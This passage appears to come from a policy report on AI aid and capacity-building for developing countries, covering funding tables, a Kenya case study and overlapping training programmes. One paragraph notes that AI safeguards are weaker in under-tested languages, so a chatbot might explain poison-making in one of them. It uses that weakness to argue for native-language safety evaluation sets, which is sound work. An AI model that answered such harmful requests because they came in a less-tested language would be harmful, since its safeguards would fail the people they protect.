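Individual governments have their own programmes. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, a year after proposing it as a way to help developing countries share in the benefits of AI. The United States, Australia, India and Japan endorsed an "accelerator" in November to widen access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific. EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026) links it to an aid plan of more than $85 million, which also covers other things. Whitehead's *AfDB Signs Three-Year AI Letter of Intent With Korea's NIA* (2026) reports that South Korea's information agency has a three-year letter of intent with the African Development Bank. Al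 Mahmoud's *Emirates Foundation links up with Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates is promoting AI philanthropy.

Companies mostly offer training and computing time. Google, the African Development Bank, UNDP's AI hub and Apolitical, a learning platform for officials, offer a free AI course for African public servants (allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026)).

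| Sponsor | Purpose | Sum | Countries served |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN (proposed Global Fund) | Skills, data, computing power | $3 billion target | The least prepared first |
| Global AI Summit on Africa | AI industries and infrastructure | $60 billion planned | Africa |
| African Development Bank and UNDP | Infrastructure, start-ups, policy, skills | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | Africa, starting with five countries |
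| Former bank president Akinwumi Adesina | New AI technology | $10 billion proposed | Africa |
| UN-backed network of centres | Training, exchanges, donated services | No known budget | Several continents |
| China's cooperation organization | International cooperation on AI | No known budget | Member countries, with a focus on developing ones |
| United States, Australia, India, Japan | Access to trusted AI | Part of a plan worth over $85 million | Indo-Pacific |
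| South Korea and the African Development Bank | AI and digital services | No known budget | Africa |
| Cineca, AWS and Microsoft | Computing time | 1.5 million chip hours | 130 African innovators |
| Google, UNDP and others | Training for officials | Free to users | Africa |

Adding up these sums or calculating a fragmentation index from them would be a mistake. Most are targets, so the index would mainly measure how much funds have announced they hope to raise. The sums also cover different periods, and two funds may be seeking the same donor's money.

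### Hardly any of the money is for safety tests

None of the sums in the table is specifically for safety testing. In a speech published by the Daily Tribune (2026), Guterres said the Global Fund was for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". Fintech News says the AI 10 Billion Initiative is for infrastructure, entrepreneurship, policy and skills. The UN's minimum package is meant to support "safe experimentation", but it doesn't list the ability to test an AI system.

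Sponsors don't publish budgets detailed enough to calculate the share that goes to safety. Some general spending will help safety indirectly, since a linguist who prepares Hausa text to train a model can also write test questions in Hausa. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI addresses safety more directly. Its founders discussed evaluation methods and assessments of AI in health care, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, but it has no known budget either.

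The strongest case for paying for tests comes from the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. In July, the panel warned that poorer countries may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026). In November, it published a brief on capacity building. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarizes the evidence that AI performs substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that people can get around its safeguards more easily in some of them. A chatbot that refuses to explain in English how to make a poison might therefore do so in a language its developers hardly tested.

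The panel sees value in evaluation sets that native speakers help to write. Translating English questions is cheaper, but the Network's joint exercises showed that a translated test can miss local law.

Such sets needn't cost much. As an invented example, suppose a set has 1,000 questions, each of which takes one person half an hour to write and two others a quarter of an hour each to check. That is 1,000 hours of work, or $20,000 at $20 an hour. Sets for 100 languages would cost $2 million, less than 0.1% of the proposed Global Fund. Even if management and computing made them ten times as expensive, they would cost less than 1% of the fund. A test of an agent that can make payments would cost more than a list of questions.

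Anyone could reuse such a set on the next model if the set's owners kept some questions private and replaced them from time to time. The panel similarly says that, of the things countries need for AI, data has the highest reuse value but attracts the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Sponsors can publicise a data centre more easily than a set of questions in Wolof.

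There is a reasonable argument for spending on other things before AI testing. A country with unreliable electricity may get more from a few trained engineers than from a test of a chatbot that few of its people use. And a government that finds the chatbot gives dangerous answers still has to persuade a foreign company to fix it. Preparing for incidents may be more urgent. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to cyberattacks and similar incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to a UN envoy's figures reported by Global Issues.

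### Kenya and its partners

Kenya is a useful case because its officials take part in several of these programmes, besides belonging to the Network of safety institutes.

| Date | Programme | Main partners | Kenya's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI Hub for Sustainable Development | Italy, the G7, UNDP | Collaborating government |
| February 2026 | Nairobi AI Forum | Italy, UNDP | Co-organizer and host |
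| February 2026 | AI 10 Billion Initiative | African Development Bank, UNDP | Host of the launch |
| July 2026 | UN-backed network of centres | Saudi Arabia, UN bodies | Founding partner |

UNDP runs the AI Hub from Rome and announced 25 partnerships at its launch (UNDP, 2025). According to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi, Italy connects its work in the city to the Mattei Plan, the Italian government's programme for Africa. Kenya's special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, opened a forum with the Italian ambassador and the head of the hub.

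Through the forum, an Italian computing centre and two American companies promised 130 African innovators 1.5 million hours on AI chips, according to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Datapoints and Web stats Nairobi AI Forum* (2026). This averages about 11,500 hours each, or one chip running day and night for 16 months. A small team could use that to adapt an existing model to a local language, but not to train a leading model from scratch.

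There are fewer partners than programmes, because UNDP takes part in three of the four in the table. It also takes part in the training for officials and in a partnership with GSMA, the mobile operators' association, to widen access to computing power (Whitehead, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*, 2026). If UNDP used one contact, one plan and one report for all of these, Kenyan officials would have much less work than the list suggests. But if each programme had its own, UNDP's programmes would add to fragmentation, as the World Bank's trust funds did.

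Kenya also co-organized the forum and helped found the network of centres, so its government presumably wanted these partners and had some influence over what they did. It would be misleading to treat every meeting its officials attend as a burden that donors imposed.

### Overload, staff loss and duplicate courses

There seems to be no public count of the days Kenyan officials spend on these programmes or the reports they write. Without one, nobody can say that the officials are overloaded. Officials in tier 0 countries are probably at greater risk of overload, but even less is known about them.

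Some of the UN's own AI programmes overlap. UNDP has an "AI Landscape Assessment" and an "AI Readiness Assessment", and UNESCO has a programme on AI for the public sector. In September 2026, another UN office launched a Blueprint that guides governments through writing an AI strategy, beginning with Lesotho, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. A small ministry could easily have to explain its electricity supply and its shortage of programmers to several UN teams. The Blueprint might instead reduce this work if it reused the earlier assessments, and Lesotho's experience should show which happens.

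Sponsors also offer similar courses. The UN's telecommunications agency runs an AI Skills Coalition with 50 partners, the German aid agency GIZ teaches officials to govern AI, and Google and its partners offer a free course. These examples show that the subjects overlap, but not that the same people take the same course twice. Duplication costs little online, where adding a student costs almost nothing, but more when three sponsors each fly the same official to a week-long workshop.

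It is hard to tell which courses work. The UN's report says that more than 87% of graduates of GIZ's course "have implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. Individual officials rarely implement a national strategy, so this would be remarkable, and ten graduates from one country could all be counting the same strategy. The scientific panel is more cautious and notes that training numbers are only a partial measure. Comparing what officials can do before and after a course would be more informative, and sponsors could use the same test.

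Staff loss is the easiest of the three problems to predict but the hardest to observe. Aid agencies hired away civil servants long before AI, and a trained AI specialist has more choices than most, including remote work for a foreign company. The UN suggests incentives for graduates to stay in their country. A sponsor could find out how serious the problem is just by checking where graduates work two years after each course, though few would want to publish the results if many had left.

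### What a country gains from rival sponsors

A small country may prefer competing sponsors to a well-coordinated group, because the group could act like the monopolist that some aid recipients face. China and the United States have different aims, companies want customers, and development banks want projects, so a capable minister can play them off against each other. Kenya already works with Italy, Saudi Arabia and the UN.

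Having several suppliers also gives some protection against losing access to AI. When the US government barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's models in June, a hospital that could switch to another company's model or to one it ran on its own computers would have been at less risk. The UN's panel stresses that countries can buy existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and a country with several sponsors is more likely to be able to try more than one of these options.

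At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said her government should buy a foreign company's models only if it can cut them off in an emergency. A government with only one supplier can hardly insist on that condition, and would hesitate to cut off the models even if it could.

But rivalry can also reduce choice. If one sponsor builds the data centre, trains the staff on its own software and stores the country's records in its own format, the country may be unable to switch when someone else makes a better offer. Free computing time can have the same effect, because a start-up that builds its product on one company's service has to pay that company's prices once the free hours run out.

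A ministry also needs a way to compare the sponsors' offers. If it had a good set of test questions in its country's languages, it could use them on both a Chinese open model and an American chatbot before signing anything. Otherwise it has to rely on the sponsors' own claims, and it may choose the sponsor with the most generous free trial.
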